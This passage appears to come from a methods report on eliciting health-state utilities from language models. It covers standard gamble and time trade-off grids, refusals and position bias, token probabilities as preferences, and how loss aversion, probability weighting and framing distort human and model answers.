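where m, the midpoint, is the model's indifference point and k is the steepness. Maximum likelihood gives k = 17.1 and m = 0.80. The standard error of the midpoint is 0.017, so the utility of severe pain is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.83.

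Expected utility theory gives a reason to use this curve. Under the theory, the gamble is worth p and the pain is worth its utility u. If the gap between the model's raw scores for the two letters is proportional to p − u, choices follow exactly this curve and m equals u. A model may well go from choosing the gamble 0 times to choosing it 20 times between two neighbouring values of p. In that case no finite k fits best, and the researcher needs to test more values of p between those two.

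The time trade-off works the same way, with Option B offering x healthy years in place of ten in pain:

| Healthy years (x) | Healthy life chosen, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 11 |
| 8 | 17 |
| 9 | 19 |

Here the midpoint is 6.9 years, so the utility is 6.9/10 = 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.73. This is lower than the standard gamble utility, as time trade-off utilities usually are in people.

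Both grids should also include zero. If the model chooses immediate death over the illness when p or x is zero, the researcher needs a version designed for states worse than dead, such as the lead-time version. A model doesn't get tired, so a researcher could run the ordinary and lead-time versions for every state and check whether they agree for states valued near zero. One grid takes 100 calls per state, or 10,200 calls for the 102 states in the UK valuation study.

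The grid also has to extend far enough. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) looked for the payment at which five models would accept another hour's wait, in countries around the world. Some answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 reached the upper limit of $25, so they set only a lower bound on the value. An alternative is to vary several features together. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) describes a full factorial design for travel choices, which covers every combination of the chosen levels, and estimates the value of time with a statistical model. A health version could combine different levels of severity, duration and risk, but the resulting utilities would depend more on the form of the statistical model.

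### Titration and direct questions

A model can also go through a titration in one conversation, as a person does in an interview, but the text it responds to then includes its earlier answers. It may repeat a pattern in those answers, or stay consistent with a choice it would rarely make again. Harada's pilot experiment hints that this effect could be strong. When both persona layouts ran in the same batch, they led to the same action in all 40 cases, but they agreed much less often in separate calls. Harada suspects that the batch linked the answers, though the settings of the pilot runs are not fully known.

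Titration also works badly when the model's choices are inconsistent. The model in the worked example turned down the gamble in three of 20 calls at p = 0.90. In a titration, any one of those answers would have placed the utility above 0.90, and no later question would have corrected the error. Researchers can avoid this risk and keep much of titration's efficiency by starting with a coarse grid and adding calls around the point where the choices switch. A call at a value of p where the model is evenly split gives about five times as much information as one where it picks the same option 95% of the time.

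The quickest method is to ask outright, "What chance of full health would make the two options equally good?" The answer may be a round number, a recalled value or the result of a formula, and it may not match what the model would choose. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, compared direct questions with choices on Gemma 2 (9B), a small Google model. They asked it to state the sure sum worth as much as each of many gambles for up to $100. They also had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, in random order and with no record of earlier choices in the prompt. The stated sums gave a coarser map of its preferences than the choices did. Zhu and colleagues then used each map to work out a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it take more or fewer risks, and the map from the choices gave them more control. This is decent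 evidence for preferring choices, although it comes from money gambles and one family of models. A direct question takes only one call, so it is worth including as a comparison.

### Refusals, ties and label habits

A model may well refuse to answer a question that trades a person's death against their pain. Suppose that at p = 0.80 the model picks the gamble five times, picks the pain nine times and refuses six times. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the gamble's share is 36%. Counting all six refusals as choices of the pain would make it 25%, and counting them all as choices of the gamble would make it 55%. One of these bounds is below half and the other is above, so the responses at 0.80 don't show whether the utility is above or below 0.80.

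Leaving out refusals is harmless only if they are unrelated to what the model would have chosen, and there is little reason to assume this. A model might refuse mainly when it would otherwise accept a risk of death. The researcher should report the share of refusals at every p and fit the curve three times: once without the refusals, once counting them all as choices of the gamble, and once counting them all as choices of the certain outcome. Rewording the prompt until the refusals stop may also change the model's choices.

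Forced choice prevents a model from replying that the options are equally good, which some critics consider a flaw in the method. A separate run could offer "equally good" as a third reply and count each tie as half a choice for each option. The run should be separate because an extra option can change how a model chooses between the original two. If the model calls the options equal at every p from 0.70 to 0.90, researchers should report that range, since the midpoint of a forced-choice curve would look more precise than the replies justify.

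Label habits are harder to spot than refusals. A model that always returned "A" would pick the gamble in exactly half of a balanced set of calls at any value of p, so it would look indifferent in the pooled data. Plotting the calls with the gamble labelled A separately from those with it labelled B would expose the habit.

A milder habit, such as favoring the first option, moves the midpoint. If being listed first adds α to the log-odds that the model chooses an option, the midpoint falls by α/k when the gamble comes first and rises by α/k when it comes second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated an average α of 1.38 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B) in choices between investments. With the steepness of the worked example, this would give a utility of 0.72 when the gamble comes first and 0.88 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives the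 correct 0.80, as long as α is about the same at every p.

### When token probabilities can count as preferences

If a model's weights are public, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the model and skip the repeated calls. The researcher must add up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same label, such as "A" with and without a space in front. It is less clear whether these probabilities express preferences, the question that motivates Buchanan and Foster's work.

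In a random utility model, each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, the choice probabilities follow the same formula that a language model uses to turn raw token scores into probabilities.

The equivalence holds for any set of scores, so it would also hold for a model that favoured some letters for no reason. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behave like utilities. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, choices between investments that differed in average return and risk. The models had to reply with a single letter without reasoning first. Where the probabilities were hidden, the researchers mostly estimated them from 20 to 50 calls per question.

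| Requirement | Scores of the twelve models | Equivalent for health states |
|---|---|---|
| Menu completeness: the reply is one of the labels | 0.758 to 1.000 | The model replies A or B |
| Reflexivity: identical options get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 | The same ten years of pain appear as both A and B |
| Monotonicity: a plainly better option wins | 1.000 | Ten healthy years beat ten in pain |
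| Transitivity: pairwise rankings never form a circle | 0.857 to 1.000 | Pairwise choices among three illnesses fit one ranking |
| Continuity: preferences switch somewhere along a path between a worse and a better option | 1.000 | The gamble's share crosses one half as p rises |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a plainly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two alone | 0.122 to 0.920 | Adding a much worse life changes nothing |

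Menu completeness is weaker than the completeness axiom of decision theory, since a model with no preferences could score 1 by always giving a valid letter. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) scored lowest, with about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the valid letters. These may include formatting marks as well as refusals.

The reflexivity score is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

so an even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.5 and a model that always picks the same label scores 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster point out that this has no economic consequence when the options are identical, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their other results show that position can also decide choices between different portfolios. They gave seven models each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose the same position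 twice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios should have been about equally attractive to the model. Health-state valuation is exposed to this problem more than most uses of choice data, because both protocols are searches for the point where two options are equally attractive.

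An "equally good" reply needs its own run because the independence scores show that a third option can affect the choice between the other two. A score of 0.5, near the middle of the range, means that the worse third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. An "equally good" reply is a different kind of third option and might have a smaller effect, but we can't assume it has none.

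Buchanan and Foster conclude that models rank options consistently, but the strength of their preferences is less stable. They measure each model's risk aversion by the weight it gives to risk relative to return. All twelve models were risk averse, and the most cautious gave risk nearly four times as much weight as the least cautious. Some models' estimates depend heavily on the prompt's layout. Llama 3.1 (8B) had a weight of 0.0091 with the original prompt and 0.00015 when the same figures appeared in a compact table, a factor of 60, though it scored 1 for monotonicity with both prompts. Most other models' estimates changed by no more than a factor of two.

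These results come from models that answered without reasoning first, but many current models do reason first. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their thinking before choosing, the position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the bonus for the first option went from 0.17 to 2.63, and for Qwen 3 (8B) it changed direction, from 0.30 to −1.14. Larger models trained to reason may do better, but researchers would have to test this and should keep the reversed orders in the meantime.

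### What a run must pass

*Dominance* is the easiest check. With p at 1 or x at 10, the model should choose full health in nearly every call. It should also prefer moderate pain to severe pain, and severe pain alone to severe pain and being unable to walk. A model that fails this check has probably misread the prompt, and the researcher should discard the run.

*Monotonicity* requires the gamble's share of choices to rise with p and the healthy life's share to rise with x. With 20 calls at each point, a fall from nine choices to eight could easily be noise, but a fall from 15 to six would be hard to explain by chance. Monotonicity should be checked separately for each order of the options, because pooling the orders can hide a fall in one of them.

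*Repeatability* means that a second run of the whole grid gives about the same midpoint. In the worked example, two midpoints that differ only by chance would be within 0.05 of each other about 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that something has changed, possibly the model itself, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Repeated calls are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. Harada found that even at zero and with a fixed random seed, the most common action for a persona came up in only 53% to 57% of runs, on average. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* warns against treating its patterns as definitive because the answers of three of its five models varied so much.

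Reversed pairs also give an estimate of how often a model makes mistakes. The simplest version of the method in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) assumes that a model picks the wrong text with the same probability ε in either order. The two answers then conflict on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs, so conflicts on 18% of pairs imply an error rate of 10%. For health states, this calculation makes sense only for pairs with a clear right answer, such as moderate and severe pain, because neither answer is wrong near the indifference point.

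A model could pass all of these checks and still have a midpoint that depends on the prompt, as the factor of 60 for Llama 3.1 (8B) suggests. A confidence interval from one prompt doesn't include this uncertainty, so the researcher should repeat the grid with at least two or three neutral rewordings and report how far the midpoint moves.

Researchers can also test the procedure on a model whose preferences are known in advance. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to weigh risk at 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new pairs of investments, their method recovered 0.000087 and 0.00456. The test used the same kind of question as the training, so it mainly shows that the estimation works. For health states, a researcher could use only standard gambles to train a model to choose as if severe pain had a utility of 0.70. The researcher could then check whether the grid returns 0.70 with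 a new wording or with a time trade-off.

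## Does loss aversion distort the answers?

Loss aversion very probably distorts people's answers. The standard gamble puts a respondent's life at risk and the time trade-off takes years away, and most people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They therefore accept less risk and give up fewer years than they otherwise would, so both methods tend to make illnesses look milder than they are. Language models show little loss aversion in one large set of money gambles, but in another set, estimates of the weight they give a loss range from almost zero to four times the weight of a gain.

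### Gains and losses from a reference point

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. Expected utility theory considers only final outcomes, but in prospect theory people compare each outcome with a *reference point*, usually what they already have or expect to have. Losses from that point count λ times as much as equal gains. Someone with λ = 2 would turn down an even chance of winning £15 or losing £10, because the possible win would need to be at least £20. People also become less sensitive further from the reference point, so the first year of life lost matters more to them than the tenth. They also treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller.

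Loss aversion seems to apply to health as well as money. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (Attema, Brouwer and L'Haridon, 2013) found it when people chose between gambles over years of life. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) estimated the loss aversion coefficient, λ, for each of 97 students in Rotterdam and found a median of 2. A quarter of the students had a λ of 1 or less and another quarter had 3.5 or more, so a single correction would be too strong for some people and too weak for others.

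### What it does to a standard gamble

Suppose that Nora, the imaginary respondent, values ten years of severe pain at 0.7 and takes those ten years as her reference point. This is a natural choice, because the standard gamble offers them for certain and only the other option changes. The treatment then brings a gain of 1 − u = 0.3 if it works and a loss of u = 0.7 if it kills her. If she takes the probabilities at face value, she is indifferent when

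p(1 − u) = λ(1 − p)u, so p = λu/(1 − u + λu)

With λ = 1 this gives p = u, as before. With λ = 2 it gives 1.4/1.7 = 0.82, so the researcher records 0.82 for a state that Nora values at 0.7. A complete cure for ten years of pain then appears to be worth 1.8 QALYs instead of 3, and a health service that relied on the lower figure would spend too little on pain relief.

The same equation is simpler in terms of odds:

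p/(1 − p) = λ × u/(1 − u)

Loss aversion multiplies the odds by λ, which raises Nora's from 7:3 to 14:3. The distortion is largest for states near the middle of the scale. With λ = 2, a utility of 0.5 is measured as 0.67, while 0.9 is measured as 0.95. This is the upward bias that Bleichrodt expected.

### What distorted probabilities add

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula in 1992 for the weight that people give to a stated probability p:

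w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, people weight probabilities at their stated values. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At γ = 0.61, a 10% chance counts as 19% and a 90% chance counts as only 71%.

Suppose a respondent treats every outcome better than death as a gain, so that probability weighting affects the answer but loss aversion does not. The indifference point then gives u = w(p) instead of u = p. If the respondent needs a 90% chance of full health to accept the gamble, their utility for life with the pain is about 0.71, and the standard gamble overstates it by 0.19. A respondent who values life with the pain at 0.7 would need a chance of about 89%.

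People give too much weight to probabilities below roughly a third, which biases standard gamble utilities downward for very bad illnesses. Most answers are well above a third, where the bias runs the other way, so Bleichrodt expects probability weighting to raise utilities in general. The time trade-off does not have this bias because it involves no probabilities.

### What happens to a time trade-off

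In the time trade-off, the loss is the years that Nora gives up. Starting from ten years in pain, a switch to x healthy years improves x years by 1 − u each and removes 10 − x years that were worth u each. If the years are otherwise of equal value to her, she is indifferent when

x(1 − u) = λ(10 − x)u, so x/10 = λu/(1 − u + λu)

This is the standard gamble formula with x/10 in place of p. With u = 0.7 and λ = 2, Nora would want 8.2 healthy years. The derivation assumes she thinks of the lost years as painful. If she thought of them as healthy, she would want 8.5.

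The value of later years pulls the answer the other way. Earlier, Nora valued t healthy years at t^0.7, and this alone lowered her time trade-off reading from 0.70 to 0.60. The combinations look like this for an illness that she values at 0.7:

| What distorts Nora's answers | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Later years count for less | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Loss aversion (λ = 2) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
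| Both of these | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both, plus the 1992 probability weights | 0.91 | 0.76 |

When each year of life has equal value, loss aversion raises standard gamble and time trade-off utilities equally. It can therefore explain why both are too high, but not, on its own, why standard gamble utilities are higher than time trade-off utilities.

With λ = 1.5 instead of 2, the upward and downward biases in Nora's time trade-off would almost exactly cancel, and she would give the correct 0.70. Bleichrodt suggested that similar cancelling happens in practice. Several studies had found that time trade-off utilities matched people's other health preferences better than standard gamble utilities did. This would be puzzling if expected utility held and the value of later years were the only problem, because the standard gamble makes no assumption about how people value duration. Cancelling biases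 would explain the finding. If the biases do cancel, correcting the time trade-off for duration alone would be a mistake, because it would remove the only bias pulling the answer down.

Reversing the question should reverse the effect of loss aversion. Suppose the questioner starts from seven healthy years and asks Nora how many years in pain would be as good. She now loses health and gains time. With λ = 2 and years of equal value, she would ask for 13 years in pain, which gives a utility of 7/13 = 0.54, compared with 0.82 from the forward question for the same illness.

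### Whether corrections close the gap

If these biases are real, removing them should make different methods agree. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites an experiment in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure used to measure it. Under expected utility, all the procedures should have given the same number.

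Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, derived correction formulas for two kinds of gamble question. One varies the probability, as the standard gamble does, and the other fixes the probability and varies the certain outcome. The corrections removed the discrepancy between the two. This is good evidence that prospect theory describes something real about gambles, but both kinds of question involve risk, unlike the time trade-off, so the result doesn't settle how the standard gamble relates to the time trade-off.

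van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, made that comparison. They asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis with both methods and analysed the answers of 43. They then corrected the standard gamble with Tversky and Kahneman's average figures, including λ = 2.25, in three ways. Each assumes a different reference point:

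| Reference point | Corrected utility | If p = 0.70 | If p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, so everything else is a gain | w⁺(p) | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Full health, so everything else is a loss | 1 − w⁻(1 − p) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The illness, so the gamble mixes a gain and a loss | w⁺(p)/(w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)) | 0.42 | 0.65 |

The plus and minus signs mark the weights for gains and losses. Replacing the weights in the last formula with p and 1 − p gives the formula derived above, solved for u.

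Correcting the standard gamble with death as the reference point brought its values closest to those from the time trade-off, while using the illness as the reference point brought them well below. Van Osch and colleagues nevertheless considered the illness the more likely reference point, because people were told to imagine it as their present state and hardly anyone thinks of immediate death as their normal situation. If they are right, the time trade-off values are too high as well. Their data also gave little support to the idea that the biases cancel out, because correcting the time trade-off for the lower value of later years barely changed the average.

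That experiment used average figures for λ and the probability weights, and could not correct the time trade-off for loss aversion. Lipman and colleagues dealt with both problems. They asked students to imagine falling ill at 50 and living to 70, and to value three fairly mild health states with each method. The same students also chose between treatments with uncertain effects on length of life, and the researchers used those choices to estimate each student's λ, probability weights and how they valued years of life.

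| State | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Gap | Corrected time trade-off | Corrected standard gamble | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21211 | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.09 | 0.492 | 0.506 | 0.01 |
| 31221 | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.10 | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.01 |
| 32341 | 0.390 | 0.518 | 0.13 | 0.279 | 0.319 | 0.04 |

The corrections closed most of the gap, and what remained was not statistically significant, but only when the researchers let each person's weights take any shape. When they instead fitted standard curves to each person's answers, including the 1992 weighting formula, gaps of 0.09 to 0.11 remained.

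For state 21211, correcting for loss aversion alone lowered the time trade-off value to 0.537 and the standard gamble value to 0.630. The gap between them stayed at 0.09, much as the shared formula would suggest. Correcting for probability weighting alone lowered the standard gamble value to 0.643, slightly below the uncorrected time trade-off value. Probability weighting therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the methods, while loss aversion raises the values from both.

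Correcting the time trade-off for the value of years lowered it, from 0.665 to 0.611 for health state 21211, whereas the 2002 prediction was that it would rise. The students probably valued years as losses from the age of 70. They minded losing the first years more than the later ones, so they gave up too few. If most people approach the task this way, every bias in the time trade-off raises its values, and none offsets the effect of loss aversion.

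### Why the corrected values are hard to trust

A person in state 21211 has slight problems walking and slight problems with usual activities. The corrected utility of 0.49 implies that the students would give up about half of their remaining life to avoid these problems. The same state has a value of 0.876 in the Dutch value set. Young students may be unusual, and even their uncorrected answers were low, but the correction moved them much further from the public's values, so the two methods could agree and both still be wrong.

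The bigger weakness is uncertainty about the reference point. In the table of three corrections, a stated chance of 70% could mean a utility of 0.42, 0.53 or 0.67, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Lipman and colleagues assumed that the illness was the reference point for both methods. They note that some people may use full health instead in standard gambles, and that they knew of no study of the reference point in time trade-offs. They also measured λ in tasks that told students to use full health until 70 as their reference point, but applied it to choices where they assumed the reference point was illness until 70.

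Such tasks may not measure loss aversion. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* raises the possibility that a general dislike of gambling affected the estimates of λ, some of which were so extreme that the researchers had to cap them. The study also tested whether loss aversion could explain why people's willingness to give up years of life differs when they imagine a child instead of an adult, and found that it could not. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, extended the corrections to states worse than dead and tried them on 150 members of the public, a better test population than students.

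Some researchers object to any correction. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, call it a bold claim that a statistical model can identify voters' preferences better than the voters can. Bleichrodt defends correction by arguing that a health service should decide by expected utility, which requires utilities free of the biases that arise when people answer questions. This argument is fairly strong for value sets, which will mostly be used to compare one period of health with another and so should not depend on how much the risk of death in an interview question bothered Nora. The argument is weaker for Nora's own treatment. If she understands the odds and still turns down an operation with an 80% chance of success, her fear of loss may be part of what she values.

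### Loss aversion in models' choices

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine chat models choices between a certain outcome and a gamble with two equally likely results. The sums ranged from £0.20 to £12. Some gambles involved only gains, some involved only losses, and some mixed a possible gain with a possible loss. The alternative to a mixed gamble was a certain £0, and only these choices can reveal loss aversion. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, with a separate prompt for each choice.

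The table gives each model's λ, estimated from the gambles that mixed wins and losses. The fit is McFadden's R² for prospect theory over all the choices, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing from how often the model gambled overall. The last column shows the result of putting each λ into the standard gamble formula for an illness with a utility of 0.7.

| Model | λ | Fit | Standard gamble reading |
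|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | −0.13 | 0.79 |

The two extreme values come from the models that prospect theory fits worst. It fits Llama 4 Maverick's choices so badly that the model's λ has little meaning. The other seven values lie between 1.03 and 1.19, which would distort a standard gamble by at most 0.04. Marks and Vollberg cite human values of 2.25 from the 1992 work and 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis, and either would add at least 0.12.

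A λ close to 1 may reflect arithmetic more than attitudes to loss. Five of the models took the gamble in at least 94% of the cases where it paid more on average than the certain option, and in at most 10% of the cases where it paid less. A model that multiplies sums by probabilities and picks the larger result will look neutral about losses. When the averages were equal, most models usually took the certain option, which can push λ slightly above 1 even without loss aversion.

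Marks and Vollberg also asked each model to rate how a win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. When each rating had its own prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as stronger than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Llama 3.1 (70B) did so only for sums above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at about +50 and large losses at about −25. When the researchers showed two of the models all the outcomes in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the money. The bias towards gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and became a bias towards losses in Kimi K2.5. A researcher who inferred λ from isolated ratings would therefore predict the wrong choices.

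Kimi K2.5's choices also depended on what else was in the prompt. In fits to all of its choices, λ was 1.07 when each choice stood alone, 1.18 when the prompt included its earlier answers and 1.28 when all the choices came in one list. For a utility of 0.7, an increase in λ from 1.07 to 1.28 would raise a standard gamble reading from 0.71 to 0.75. The change is modest, but it is another reason to ask each question in a new conversation.

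### Why λ alone can mislead

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found no such agreement. They gave seven models three series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, adapted from an experiment with people. The first two series were meant to measure attitudes to risk and distortions of probability, and the third loss aversion. They repeated each question and fitted one λ and one γ per model. They considered a fit reliable if its R² was at least 0.10 and its predictions of how often the model chose the safer lottery were off by no more than 0.20 on average.

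Because this version of prospect theory uses the same γ for gains and losses, the standard gamble formula has a simple extension:

p/(1 − p) = (λ × u/(1 − u))^(1/γ)

The last two columns apply the formula to a utility of 0.7, first with λ alone and then with both parameters.

| Model | λ | γ | Reliable fit | Reading from λ | Reading from λ and γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.01 | 0.75 | No | 0.02 | 0.01 |
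| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.01 | 3.65 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.57 | 0.58 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 1.21 | 0.87 | Yes | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 1.91 | 0.90 | No | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 2.89 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.68 |

GPT-5 mini's λ of 4 makes it look twice as loss averse as a typical person, yet its standard gamble reading would be nearly correct. Its γ is far above 1, so it shrinks small chances much more than large ones, treating a 10% chance as about 0.1% and a 90% chance as about 82%. The risk of death therefore counts for little, which almost exactly offsets the effect of λ. A researcher who corrected the model's answers for λ would also need to correct them for γ.

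The extreme values are suspect in any case. Wang and colleagues describe the two values of 0.01 as boundary values that suggest irregular choices, and 4.00 may be another boundary, since it is a round number. Their threshold for a reliable fit is also low. Even the best R² was only 0.225, about the same as GPT-4o mini's in the other experiment. Qwen 2.5 (7B) passes the threshold, though its λ implies almost no weight on losses.

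The two experiments differ in ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues mostly used small models, and they told GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values. The other experiment didn't forbid this, and its models often chose as if they had done the calculation. It also used only 50% chances, so it can't show how a model treats a 90% chance of full health. Probabilities like that matter most in a standard gamble, and for them γ may be as important as λ.

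### From money to health

All of these values come from gambles over money, and there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to health. In a money gamble, a model can find the better option by multiplying. In a standard gamble, multiplying can reduce the choice to eight expected healthy years or ten years in pain, but the model still has to judge how bad the pain is. Death is also a different kind of loss from losing money. A model trained to be careful about harm might avoid any option that mentions death, which would look like a very high λ.

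A researcher could measure loss aversion over health directly with a pair of time trade-offs. In the first prompt, a person has ten years of severe pain ahead, and a treatment would restore full health but leave only x years. In the second, the person has x healthy years ahead, and a treatment would extend life to ten years but cause severe pain throughout. Both prompts have the same two outcomes and differ only in the starting point. If the model has no loss aversion, the two grids will have the same midpoint. With u = 0.7, λ = 2 and years of equal value, the midpoints would be 8.2 and 5.4 years.

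The two midpoints are enough to estimate both unknowns. Write r₁ and r₂ for the midpoints divided by ten, and convert each to odds, o = r/(1 − r). Then

λ = √(o₁/o₂) and u/(1 − u) = √(o₁ × o₂)

For example, midpoints of 7.5 and 6.5 years would give λ = 1.27 and a utility of 0.70. Unlike the corrections for human respondents, this method doesn't take λ from a different task. It still assumes that the model uses the person's current prospects as its reference point and that each year has equal value.

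A model that is simply reluctant to recommend treatment would produce the same pattern as a loss-averse one. To separate the two, the researcher can say in half of the prompts that the treatment will go ahead unless the model cancels it. In those prompts, a loss-averse model should still favour the person's current prospects, whereas a model that is reluctant to act should let the treatment go ahead.

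## Does the wording of the outcomes change the answers?

Wording changes people's answers, sometimes by a lot. People choose differently when they hear that a treatment has a 90% chance of cure than when they hear that the same treatment has a 10% chance of death, so a standard gamble can give the same illness two different utilities. For language models trained to reason, wording has little effect when the choice is a simple gamble for money. It has more effect when the gamble is part of a story or the choice is about who dies.

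*Description invariance* is the principle that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if a person would, on reflection, recognise them as the same problem. A framing effect violates this principle. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, consider the principle so basic that theorists usually assume it without listing it as an axiom.

### Six hundred lives

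In the best-known demonstration that wording can change choices, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The two groups' options differed only in wording, but 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

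Prospect theory explains this by a change in reference point. The word "saved" prompts people to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" prompts them to start from none and count losses. Suppose n lives count as n^0.7, as healthy years did for Nora. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 46% as much as saving 600, and the gamble is worth 33% as much, so the certain option is more attractive. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are 75% as bad as 600, and the gamble is 67% as bad, so the gamble is less bad. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because both options in the second version contain only losses and λ multiplies them equally.

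Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes the result as robust across hundreds of studies, though its size varies with the design.

It is less clear whether the framing effect shows that people are irrational. Mandel (2015) objects in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Saving at least 200 is better than letting at least 400 die, so a person who reads the numbers this way has a good reason to change their choice when the wording changes. In Mandel's experiment about 600 people in a war-torn region, 64% of participants said they had read the number as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the certain option gave both halves of the outcome (200 saved and 400 not saved), most people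 read the numbers as exact, and the frame no longer affected their choices.

If ambiguity causes the framing effect, adding the word "exactly" should remove it. Mandel tried this with about 38 people in each group. Without "exactly", 58% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, but the reduction in the framing effect was not statistically significant. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and still found a strong framing effect. A colleague of theirs uses "exactly" in a yearly class exercise, where 63% of students chose the certain option for lives saved and 25% for deaths, among 250 students.

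This is fairly convincing evidence that the ambiguity is not the main cause. It doesn't address Mandel's finding about giving both halves, but that finding has another explanation, which is that an option that mentions both the saved and the dead no longer has a single frame. Under either explanation, a standard gamble should state the chance of cure and the chance of death together.

### Surgery or radiation

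In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some people saw how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each point in time, and others saw how many would be dead.

| Out of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
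|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Of the 247 people who saw the survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who saw the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to the top row, where cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller for the experienced physicians than for the patients.

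Surgery also looked better when McNeil and colleagues gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at each point. This changes the information as well as the wording, so the result doesn't violate invariance, but it does show that questions about years and questions about risks may get different answers.

### One gamble, two utilities

The top row is close to a standard gamble. Suppose Nora has a milder illness that she values at 0.8, and a treatment has a 90% chance of curing her but otherwise kills her. If the questioner describes it as "a 90% chance of a cure", she focuses on the gain and might weigh losses at λ = 1.5. If the questioner mentions "a 10% chance of death", she might weigh them at λ = 2.5. Her utility of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and loss aversion multiplies these odds by λ. She therefore accepts the treatment under the first wording, where she needs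 odds of 6 to 1 (an 86% chance of a cure), but refuses it under the second, where she needs 10 to 1 (91%).

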